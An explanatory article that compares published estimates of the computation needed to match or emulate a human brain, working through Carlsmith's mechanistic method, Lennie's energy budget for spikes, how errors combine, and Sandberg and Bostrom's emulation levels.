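# Checking estimates of the computing power needed for AI and brain emulation

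## What the estimates measure

Estimates of the brain's computing power measure how much arithmetic a machine would have to do to match a human brain or reproduce its workings. The mathematician John von Neumann published an early one in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others later used such estimates to forecast when computers would match people, and neuroscientists have made others while planning simulations on supercomputers.

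The estimates range from about 1e12 to 1e43 operations per second, a span of 31 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number after the "e" counts the zeros, so 1e12 is a 1 followed by twelve zeros, or a trillion, and 4e17 is a 4 followed by seventeen zeros. Some of this spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but a good deal more comes from people answering different questions and counting different things. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) give a single table of computing requirements that runs from 1e15 to 1e43 for the same brain, depending on how finely a model follows the brain's chemistry.

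Three detailed studies address different questions. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote their roadmap at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, after a 2007 workshop, to set out what it would take to scan a brain and run it as software. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain can do. His colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his work in her 2020 report, Bio Anchors, which forecast AI using biologically based guesses at the computation needed to train it.

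### The unit

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP is also the unit for the total number of operations in a computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the unit for the rate. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate, which makes the two easy to confuse. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training at a total of 1e25 FLOP. A machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s would need about 317 years to perform that many operations.

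For comparison with hardware, Carlsmith used Nvidia's V100 chip (about 1e14 FLOP/s for some $10,000) and the Fugaku supercomputer (about 4e17 FLOP/s for some $1 billion). Chips have since become much faster. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives about 5e16 FLOP/s for a single Nvidia Rubin accelerator of 2026, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers, which have only sixteen possible bit patterns. Operations on less precise numbers take less energy. On Nvidia's B200, operations per joule rise about tenfold, from 4e12 to 4e13, when precision drops from 16 bits to 4. A FLOP/s figure given without a precision is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten, in addition to any uncertainty about the brain.

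Many of the older brain estimates were made in bits, instructions, "calculations" or synaptic operations, and other people converted them to FLOP/s later. The nanotechnologist Robert Freitas's 1996 estimate appears in Sandberg and Bostrom's list as 1e14 bits per second. Freitas then divided by the 64-bit words of a supercomputer to get about a trillion FLOP/s, which puts the same estimate at the very bottom of the published range. Sandberg and Bostrom list the philosopher Paul Thagard's estimate, based on the brain's proteins, as 1e23, while Carlsmith lists it as 1e21. The two reviews differ by seven orders of magnitude on the physicist Jack Tuszynski's estimate, which is based on filaments inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom found that even the conversion factor between instructions per second and FLOP/s, two standard measures of computer speed, varied from machine to machine by at least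 a hundredfold.

A few entries are not believable. The same list includes a 2003 estimate that puts the brain's memory, in bits, at 1 followed by 8,432 zeros, far more than any material object could hold under known physics. AI Impacts (2015), a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, reprinted the list and warned that some of it did not look credible. The full range of 31 orders of magnitude is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain a careful estimator should be.

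### Three questions

These estimates give the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, needed to run a system that performs as well as a brain. Only the system's inputs and outputs matter, so it can work in any way internally. Carlsmith's examples of tasks include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average referee would. The estimates don't address whether the system is conscious or is in any sense the same person as somebody.

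Emulating a brain is a more demanding project. Whole-brain emulation starts from one particular brain, which researchers would scan in detail and turn into a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom separate this from mere simulation, and they put the difference formally. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I, and follows the rules

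x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do. A brain would fail the strict version of this test, since its dynamics are very probably chaotic and two copies with slightly different starting points would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, which evidently does not prevent thought.

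Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, compare a language model trained on a person's diary with an emulation of that person's brain. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain.

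If a brain emulation runs on some number of FLOP/s, that number is also enough to perform the brain's tasks, because the emulation performs them. But a system that performs those tasks with far fewer FLOP/s may provide no evidence about how many an emulation needs.

Estimates for training give a total in FLOP. Developers train a machine learning system by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting it as they go. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that takes about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself in training. A computer that can run a system may therefore be far too small to train it. The computation needed for training also depends on the computation needed to run the system, since each pass through the examples means running it,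 and this is why Cotra needed a figure for the brain.

### The parts of a brain

Most estimates of the computing power needed to run or emulate a brain begin with its nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron has a body, a tree of branches called dendrites, which mostly receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon, which carries signals away. The axon branches at its end and connects to other cells, typically on their dendrites, at junctions called synapses. At rest, a neuron has a voltage of around −70 millivolts across its membrane. When incoming signals raise this to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

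A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers usually represent the expected size of the push with a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are one way a brain learns. Most estimators count "spikes through synapses", each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

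The brain also contains glial cells. Some of them respond to signals at individual synapses and may contribute directly to the brain's work, though biologists long thought that glia mainly supported neurons.

Researchers know the number of neurons in the brain to within about ten per cent, but they know the number of synapses, which most estimators multiply by, only to within a factor of ten. Carlsmith cites a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues of 86.1 billion neurons in an adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion, along with a nearly equal number of other cells. The usual range for synapses is 1e14 to 1e15, or very roughly 1,200 to 12,000 for each neuron.

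### Enough, minimum and equivalent

People who give a figure for the brain's computing power may mean an amount that is enough to match the brain, the smallest amount that could match it, or an amount in some way equivalent to it. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with someone deciding how many bricks to buy for a bridge over the local river. If the bridge already there is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, and the minimum can be no higher. The minimum could be much lower, but counting the bricks won't show how much lower, because the existing bridge is only one working design and its builders may have used more bricks than they needed.

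Like the old bridge, the brain is an existing system that does the job. A computer model that captured everything relevant about the brain would perform the same tasks, so the computing power needed to run that model would be enough. Showing that less would fail requires knowing the limits of every possible method, including methods that no brain uses, and neuroscience does not provide that knowledge. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to work close to the maximum possible efficiency on at least some tasks, and to use most of its resources in doing so. If he is right, facts about the brain are much more direct evidence of the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

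So estimates that seem to contradict each other may all be true. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, then so is 1e43. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts less than a 10% chance on more than 1e21 being required, but neither statement gives a lower limit. Anyone arguing from a high estimate that human-level machines are far away has to show that this much computation is necessary, which is much harder than showing that it is enough.

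"Equivalent" is the hardest word to define. If the old bridge is made of steel, we can't say how many bricks it is equivalent to until someone explains what they want to know, even though bricks can make a bridge. Carlsmith tries several ways of making the word precise for brains. One is to ask for the least computation that could do the brain's tasks in a brain-like way, but the number changes with how brain-like the system has to be. Another is to ask how much computation will be needed by the systems engineers actually manage to find, which depends on future AI research.

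He also tests definitions of computing capacity on an ordinary chip. A good definition should give the chip's real speed, which is 1e14 FLOP/s for a V100. Defining capacity as the computation needed to simulate the chip transistor by transistor fails badly, since the simulation would need far more arithmetic than the chip performs. The definition he finds promising is the least computation needed to match the hardest useful work an ideal programmer could get out of the machine. This works for a V100, but for a brain it is unclear what would count as programming it and what would count as rebuilding it.

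Sharma writes that how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", so he adopts 1e16 FLOP/s, within a range of 1e15 to 1e17, as a rough unit for comparing energy budgets. This is harmless as long as nobody later treats the unit as a requirement.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

A processor needs memory to hold the numbers it works on and enough bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, to fetch them in time. Carlsmith sets both aside by assuming that the machine has enough of each to keep its arithmetic units busy, but not an absurd surplus. With unlimited memory, a machine could look up ready-made answers in a giant table and do hardly any arithmetic.

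The assumption leaves out a large memory requirement. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would fill the memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, while ten V100s would supply 1e15 FLOP/s. On these crude figures, someone who bought hardware by the FLOP/s estimate alone would have hundreds or thousands of times too little memory.

Designers can sometimes trade one resource for another. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation, so he had the program regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. This saved memory but required more arithmetic, so the program's FLOP count partly reflects the memory shortage. Views on which resource is most limiting have also changed. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious obstacle to emulation than storage. Zanichelli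 and colleagues now name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

A computer with ample FLOP/s and memory still needs the right program to do what a brain does. This was the standard objection to Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, and both men tried to answer it. Carlsmith qualifies his headline figure with "given the right software" and leaves open how hard that software would be to make. Estimates of training computation partly address this problem, because training uses computation and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand.

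## How a total for running a brain is built from its parts

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain, and he gives the most weight to the one he calls the mechanistic method. In it, he divides the brain's signalling into parts, estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model each part, and adds up the results. His total is between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

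The method leaves out most of what goes on inside a cell. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested the reason to Carlsmith: a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that turned each cell's incoming signals into the right outgoing ones would therefore do what the brain does, even without most of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith's sum has four terms:

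total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

Synaptic transmission is the effect of each arriving spike on the receiving neuron. A firing decision is whatever process determines whether a neuron spikes, given its inputs.

### Spikes through synapses

For synaptic transmission, Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

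He uses 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. The three low values multiply to 1e13 FLOP/s and the three high values to 1e17.

Synapses are hard to count. They are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see them, and they start to decay soon after death.

The calculation needs an average firing rate over all neurons, including the quiet ones, and this average is easy to overestimate. Certain neurons in slices of human cortex can fire more than 300 times a second, and AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* quotes *MIT Technology Review*, which puts the rate for neurons in general at around 100. Recordings from living brains usually show much lower rates, between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more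 than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that ordinary recordings miss them.

The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used 1, and another neuroscientist, Konrad Kording, suggested roughly 10. Carlsmith chose a lower range, mainly because of the energy needed to produce spikes.

### The energy cost of spikes

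In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated how often neurons in the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can fire with the energy available. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which they make using energy from glucose. Brain scans show that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, 475 grams of cortex produces 3.4e21 ATP molecules per minute.

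About half of this, 1.7e21 molecules per minute, goes to the pumps that move sodium and potassium back across cell membranes. Most of that, 1.3e21, is used to hold resting neurons and glia at their normal voltage. The remaining 3.9e20 or so is used to restore the balance after spikes.

To find the cost of one spike, Lennie scaled up an earlier analysis of rat neurons. A human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses, and each of its spikes disturbs the ion balance in all the cells it reaches. Lennie put the pumping cost at 2.2e9 ATP molecules per spike. AI Impacts writes out the last step:

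3.9e20 ÷ (60 × 2.2e9 × 1.9e10) = 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

The 60 converts minutes to seconds, and 1.9e10 is the number of neurons in the neocortex.

With an average this low, single cells can still fire as fast as physiologists observe, as long as few do so at once. If active neurons fire at 50 spikes per second and the rest stay silent, the energy supply supports one active neuron in 312. If the average across all neurons were 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. At an average of 100, the cortex would use 79 times its normal amount. That is about seven times what the entire body uses, since Lennie attributes 44% of the brain's energy use to the cortex and 20% of an adult body's to the brain.

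Lennie also checked how much the answer depends on each input. If synapses fail to respond to 20% of spikes, instead of the 50% he assumed, the sustainable firing rate falls to 0.12, and if they fail 80% of the time it rises to 0.24. Nerve fibres a quarter thicker than a rodent's would raise it to 0.26. The highest glucose figure in the literature, 0.60, would raise it to 0.51.

The answer is more sensitive to the share of energy that goes to the pumps. The rate is 0.30 if that share is 60% instead of 50%, but only 0.02 if it is 40%. The effect is so large because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. Estimates that rely on such subtraction deserve particular suspicion.

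When Lennie set several inputs at once to values that favoured a high rate, he got 0.94 spikes per second, well above the result of any single change. Carlsmith treats this as an overestimate and takes 1 as his upper figure. The rate for the whole brain could still be higher, because Lennie's calculation covers only the neocortex, which has less than a quarter of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith accepts that 10 spikes per second is possible, which would add an order of magnitude to the top of his range. For that to be right, though, Lennie would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

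Lennie's figures also give an estimate of how many spikes reach synapses each second. His density of 7e8 synapses per cubic millimetre implies about 3.3e14 synapses in the neocortex. At 0.16 spikes per second each, they would receive about 5e13 spikes per second. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second.

### From one FLOP to a hundred

In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Artificial neural networks usually need two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their units pass on graded values. A spike is either present or absent, so the weight can be added without multiplying it first.

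The addition needn't be very precise. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found say that a synaptic weight holds around 5 bits of information or less, and one gives the resolution of a neuron's voltage as 6 to 7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

Real synapses are more complicated, partly because they are unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter at a given site ranges from below 10% to above 90%. Paul Christiano thought a program could imitate this randomness with little computation by drawing numbers from a simple random distribution. Most neural network models leave the randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates it in some more complex way.

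A spike's effect also takes time to build up and fade, as channels in the receiving cell open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per spike for this. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar has in mind, but finds it plausible that the timing matters, since it affects when the receiving neuron fires. Zador and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thought a model could summarise these effects fairly easily or do without them.

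Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything else he might have missed. This input accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between 1e13 and 1e17. He also counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving, which keeps the total far lower than if he counted it at every time step.

### Firing decisions

Deciding when each neuron fires can add substantially to the total, even though a brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. A model may have to check a thousand times a second whether a neuron should fire, while a synapse receives a spike once a second or less, so the more frequent checks can make up for the smaller number of neurons. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter, however, told Carlsmith that the computing power needed for these decisions would be negligible.

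Carlsmith uses three models of a neuron as reference points, each scaled up to 1e11 neurons:

| Model | FLOPs per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit (ReLU) | 1 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | about 1e17 |

The simple unit, which comes from artificial neural networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich designed his model, which has only two equations, to reproduce the main firing patterns of real neurons, such as spiking that slows down under a steady input. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the flow of different ions across the neuron's membrane. Carlsmith uses the version that treats the whole neuron as a single compartment, with no branches.

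His best guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than a brain simulation needs. Simpler models can predict much of what neurons do. In one of the seventeen results he lists, a simple model predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed one to within two milliseconds. Another simple model matched the spike times of real cortical cells with a score of 50%, or 72% after allowing for the cells' own variation between trials.

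These results are hard to interpret. Many of the experiments used cells in a dish, and some injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. When the target is a detailed model instead of a real neuron, that model may itself be inaccurate. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions need to be, because nobody knows what most neurons do. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting when people in a conversation will speak and how loudly, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

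He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in this term. Inputs that arrive on the same branch can interact before they reach the cell body, so their combined effect differs from their sum. Amodei argued that this can't add very much computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies one nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, would raise the total to 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. Since dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these operations than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about eleven.

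Several experts were sympathetic to this argument, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. The argument's elevenfold limit also doesn't carry over to Carlsmith's count of one FLOP per arriving spike, because the neuron in the example processes every input at every step, which takes much more computation. And one group of researchers needed a large neural network to imitate a single detailed model neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would take about 2e21 FLOP/s.

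The experts disagreed about how much detail is needed. Zador thought very simple spiking models, or something like them, would be enough. Christiano couldn't think of a computation for which the extra detail in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would be useful. But Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a nematode worm, thought very simplified neurons were unlikely to be enough, and De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity. Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view, perhaps a majority, would favor the simpler models.

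That is weak support. Many of the people Carlsmith interviewed said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, could come from gut feeling, the tradition someone trained in, or a wish for their own research to be important or tractable. He also suspects that his way of finding experts favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

### Learning and other signals

Learning changes synaptic weights and other properties of neurons, so a model of everything the brain can do has to include it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning per spike through a synapse, though it may take less than 1.

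The argument for the low figure is that many of the changes happen slowly. An adult human brain seems to gain hundreds of new neurons a day at most. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small protrusions on dendrites that carry synapses disappear and form over two weeks. Even if each such event took a great many FLOPs to model, these events would add little to the computation needed for 1e14 spikes per second. But other changes are much quicker, and some depend on the order of two spikes only a few milliseconds apart. Even rare changes may require frequent computation, since a synapse might have to monitor its activity constantly to make them.

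For the higher figures, Carlsmith looked at learning rules that researchers already use. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. It takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps stop new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that it takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse.

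Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. Kording thought the brain might also be adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses, and this could require many more FLOPs.

Carlsmith uses Lennie's energy budget for the neocortex as a further check, but he seems to count one item twice. He attributes 28% of the energy to holding neurons at their resting voltage, 13% to reversing the ion flows from spikes, and another 13% to spiking itself. These add up to more than half, so if computation is proportional to energy, including learning could at most double the computation needed for signalling. Lennie's budget has only one 13% item, nearly all of it for reversing the ion flows. The correct share is about 41%, which makes the limit a factor of about 2.4, but the difference is unimportant at this level of precision. The assumption that computation is proportional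 to energy is doubtful, because some processes that use very little energy would take an enormous amount of arithmetic to simulate.

Carlsmith adds nothing to the total for the remaining signals. Neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift between cells, act slowly and on whole groups of neurons, and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. The electric fields around active neurons shift a neighbouring neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. Glial cells, which roughly match neurons in number, would at most about double the total if each took as much computing power to model as a neuron.

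Carlsmith's case is weakest for electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to another. They are fast, so a model might have to update them at every step. If the model takes a thousand steps a second and ordinary synapses receive about one spike a second, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to need less computation in total. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

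### How errors combine in a product

Taking logarithms turns the product for synaptic transmission into a sum:

log(total) = log(synapses) + log(spikes per second) + log(FLOPs per spike)

If one input is too high by a factor of ten, so is the total. Two such errors make the total too high by a factor of a hundred, but errors in opposite directions cancel.

The midpoints of Carlsmith's ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per spike, which multiply to about 1e15 FLOP/s. The synapse count and the firing rate could each be half an order of magnitude higher or lower, and the FLOPs per spike a whole order. If all three are at their low ends or all at their high ends, the total shifts by 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 orders of magnitude, which gives Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

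For the total to reach 1e17, though, all three inputs have to be at the top of their ranges together. Say each has a 5% chance of being higher than its top value. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are higher is about 1 in 8,000. Assuming also that each error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the half-widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.2

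This gives a range of about 6e13 to 1.7e16, with the same probability of containing the true value as each of the original ranges.

The input with the widest range adds the most uncertainty to the total. Knowing the exact number of synapses would reduce the total's uncertainty only from 1.2 orders of magnitude to 1.1, while narrowing the FLOPs per spike from a factor of ten either way to a factor of three would reduce it to about 0.9. A better understanding of what a synapse has to compute would therefore help more than better anatomy.

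All this assumes that the errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the combined half-width is √(1.5 + 2.5r) orders of magnitude. That is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and the full 2 at a correlation of 1. Multiplying the extremes together is correct when the correlation is 1, because a person who is wrong about one input is then wrong about all of them in the same direction.

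Some correlations have the opposite effect. In Lennie's calculation, about 61% of the energy for a spike is used at synapses, so a neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike. If neurons had three times as many synapses, each spike would take about 2.2 times as much energy, and on the same energy supply neurons could fire only about 45% as often. The number of spikes through synapses would rise by about a third instead of tripling. Carlsmith mentions in a note that the energy supply may rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate, but he doesn't use this to narrow his range.

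### How errors combine in a sum

When a few terms are added rather than multiplied, the size of the total depends mostly on the largest term. Three terms of 1e15 FLOP/s add up to 3e15, about half an order of magnitude more than one term alone. If one term is 1e17 and two are 1e15, the total is 1.02e17. Even if both smaller terms were five times too low, the correct total would be only 1.1e17.

Carlsmith's estimates for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning each range from about 1e13 to 1e17, so strictly their total should range from 3e13 to 3e17. He keeps the original range because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

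The ends of a total's range can still be misleading, because one high term is enough to make the total high, while the total is low only if every term is low. Suppose that each of the three terms is independent and uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale between 1e13 and 1e17. Each has a median of 1e15, but the chance that all three are below that is only one in eight. The median of the largest term is about 1.5e16, and the median of the sum is higher still. If the three terms instead always rise and fall together, the sum is three times any one of them, with a median of 3e15.

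So correlation widens the range of a product, and in this sum it also lowers the middle value. Carlsmith's terms are closer to the correlated case because he didn't estimate them separately. He started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and noticed that allowing 10 to 100 times more would cover various complications in the other terms. The three ranges are similar because of this procedure.

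The same issue comes up in Carlsmith's long list of reasons why the total could be too low, which includes higher firing rates, more complex dendrites, learning that takes more computation, and important signals from glia. If there were ten independent reasons, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right would be 65%. But the reasons may be linked. For example, if synapses can do very sophisticated computation, dendrites probably can too. He also thinks that experts tend to prefer either simple or complex models in general, so if those who prefer simple ones are wrong about one part of the brain, they may be wrong about others. If all ten reasons were either right or wrong together, the chance that at least one is right would be only 10%.

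The total may also be too high. Thousands of neurons in a local network can vary together so that about ten variables describe their activity, which means a model might not need to simulate each neuron separately. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger overall.

For a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain, he gives only about a 60% chance that the minimum is between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. He gives a 15% chance that it is lower, 20% that it is between 1e17 and 1e21, and 5% that it is higher still. This spread is much wider than the calculation with independent errors would justify. It should be wider, because that calculation assumes that the formula is correct and only the inputs are uncertain.

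### Estimates that share a recipe

Most of the many earlier estimates in the same range as Carlsmith's multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and count each arriving spike as one operation, or as a few bits. Because they share this method, they may support his figures less than their number might suggest. The table below lists five of them, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the engineer Carver Mead, Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark, with their inputs. The last column recalculates each estimate from its synapse count, using Lennie's firing rate and one operation per spike.

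| Estimate | Synapses | Rate per second | Published total | Total at 0.16 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 | 1.6e14 |
| Mead (1990) | 1e16 | 10 | 1e16 | 1.6e15 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5e14 | 100 | 1e17 | 8e13 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 | 1.6e13 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 1.6e14 |

Bostrom counted 5 bits for each signal. Kurzweil's 200 is calculations per connection, which has the same role as a firing rate. Mead's inputs multiply to 1e17, which doesn't match his total.

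Merkle, Mead and Kurzweil published totals within a factor of two, but if they had used the same firing rate, their totals would have differed by a factor of a hundred. Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle but a firing rate twenty times as high, so the differences nearly cancelled. Mead's total is close to Merkle's only because of the error in his arithmetic. Four of the five firing rates are far above what Lennie's energy calculation allows, even with every assumption in its favour.

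More people repeating the calculation wouldn't make it more reliable. If a spike through a synapse takes a thousand FLOPs to model, all five estimates are too low for the same reason. If the brain's work depends only on the average activity of large groups of neurons, they may all be too high. Carlsmith also says that none of these estimates is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong.

Sarpeshkar's later and more elaborate estimate differs only partly from the others. He multiplied 2.4e14 synapses by 5 spikes per second and about 50 FLOPs per spike to get a lower bound of 6e16 FLOP/s. Unlike most of the others, he asked what a synapse computes, but much of his higher total comes from the firing rate. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same synapses and FLOPs per spike would give about 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

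Merkle also made a second estimate that doesn't require counting synapses or guessing a firing rate. He estimated the energy needed to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along the way, which gave about 2e15 synaptic operations per second, a fifth of his other figure. This is a partly independent check on the number of spikes through synapses, but not on how many FLOPs each one needs, which is the most uncertain of the three inputs.

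## How the level of detail changes an emulation estimate

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is for matching a brain's performance. The computing power an emulation needs also depends on how much of the brain's biology it has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail and gave totals for eight of them. They adapted the levels from a list John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop.

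### The levels

Each total is a product of three inputs:

items in the model × FLOPs per item at each step × time steps per second

A population model needs the least computing power of the eight. It lumps neurons into 1e8 groups, with 1e13 connections between them, and tracks only the average activity of each group. Updating every connection 100 times a second, at one FLOP per update, takes 1e15 FLOP/s.

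A spiking network has all 1e11 neurons and 1e15 connections, and it tracks when each neuron fires and how the state of each synapse changes. The time step is a millisecond, which is short enough to record the order of spikes, and some learning depends on that order.

An electrophysiological model divides each neuron's branches into short compartments, about as many as there are synapses, and calculates the voltage, currents and ion concentrations in each one. Ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond, which sets the time step.

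A model of the metabolome, the set of small molecules in a cell, has ten times as many compartments and tracks about a hundred concentrations in each, including those of neurotransmitters. Finer models add the cell's proteins and the states and locations of protein complexes. Of the models with a total estimate, the one that needs the most computing power tracks every molecule in the brain in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second.

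| Level | Items | FLOPs per item | Steps per second | Published FLOP/s | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| Spiking network | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 | 1e19 |
| Electrophysiology | 1e15 | 1,000 per millisecond | 10,000 | 1e22 | 1e21 |
| Metabolome | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 | 1e25 |
| Proteome | 1e19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 | 1e26 |
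| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 | 1e27 |
| Distribution of complexes | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 1e43 |

The total for simulating single molecules is 28 orders of magnitude higher than the total for the population model. Shorter time steps account for 13 of these, more items for 12, and more arithmetic per item for only 3. The arithmetic per item is the least convincing input. It is set at 1,000 FLOPs for a chemical concentration, a protein state and a single molecule alike, so the figure is probably a placeholder.

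As an emulation becomes more detailed, the memory it needs grows much more slowly than the computing power, because a computer can overwrite the old state of the model at each step. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network, 10,000 for electrophysiology and a million for the metabolome. Going from the spiking network to the metabolome multiplies the memory by 125 and the published FLOP/s by ten million.

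### Redoing the arithmetic

Anyone can check this table by multiplying its inputs. Carlsmith noticed that the spiking network entry doesn't follow from the method used for the other entries. With 1e15 connections, 10 FLOPs per connection per step and 1,000 steps a second, the total is 1e19 FLOPs per second, not the published 1e18. That figure would be right for 1e14 connections, the low end of the usual range for synapses.

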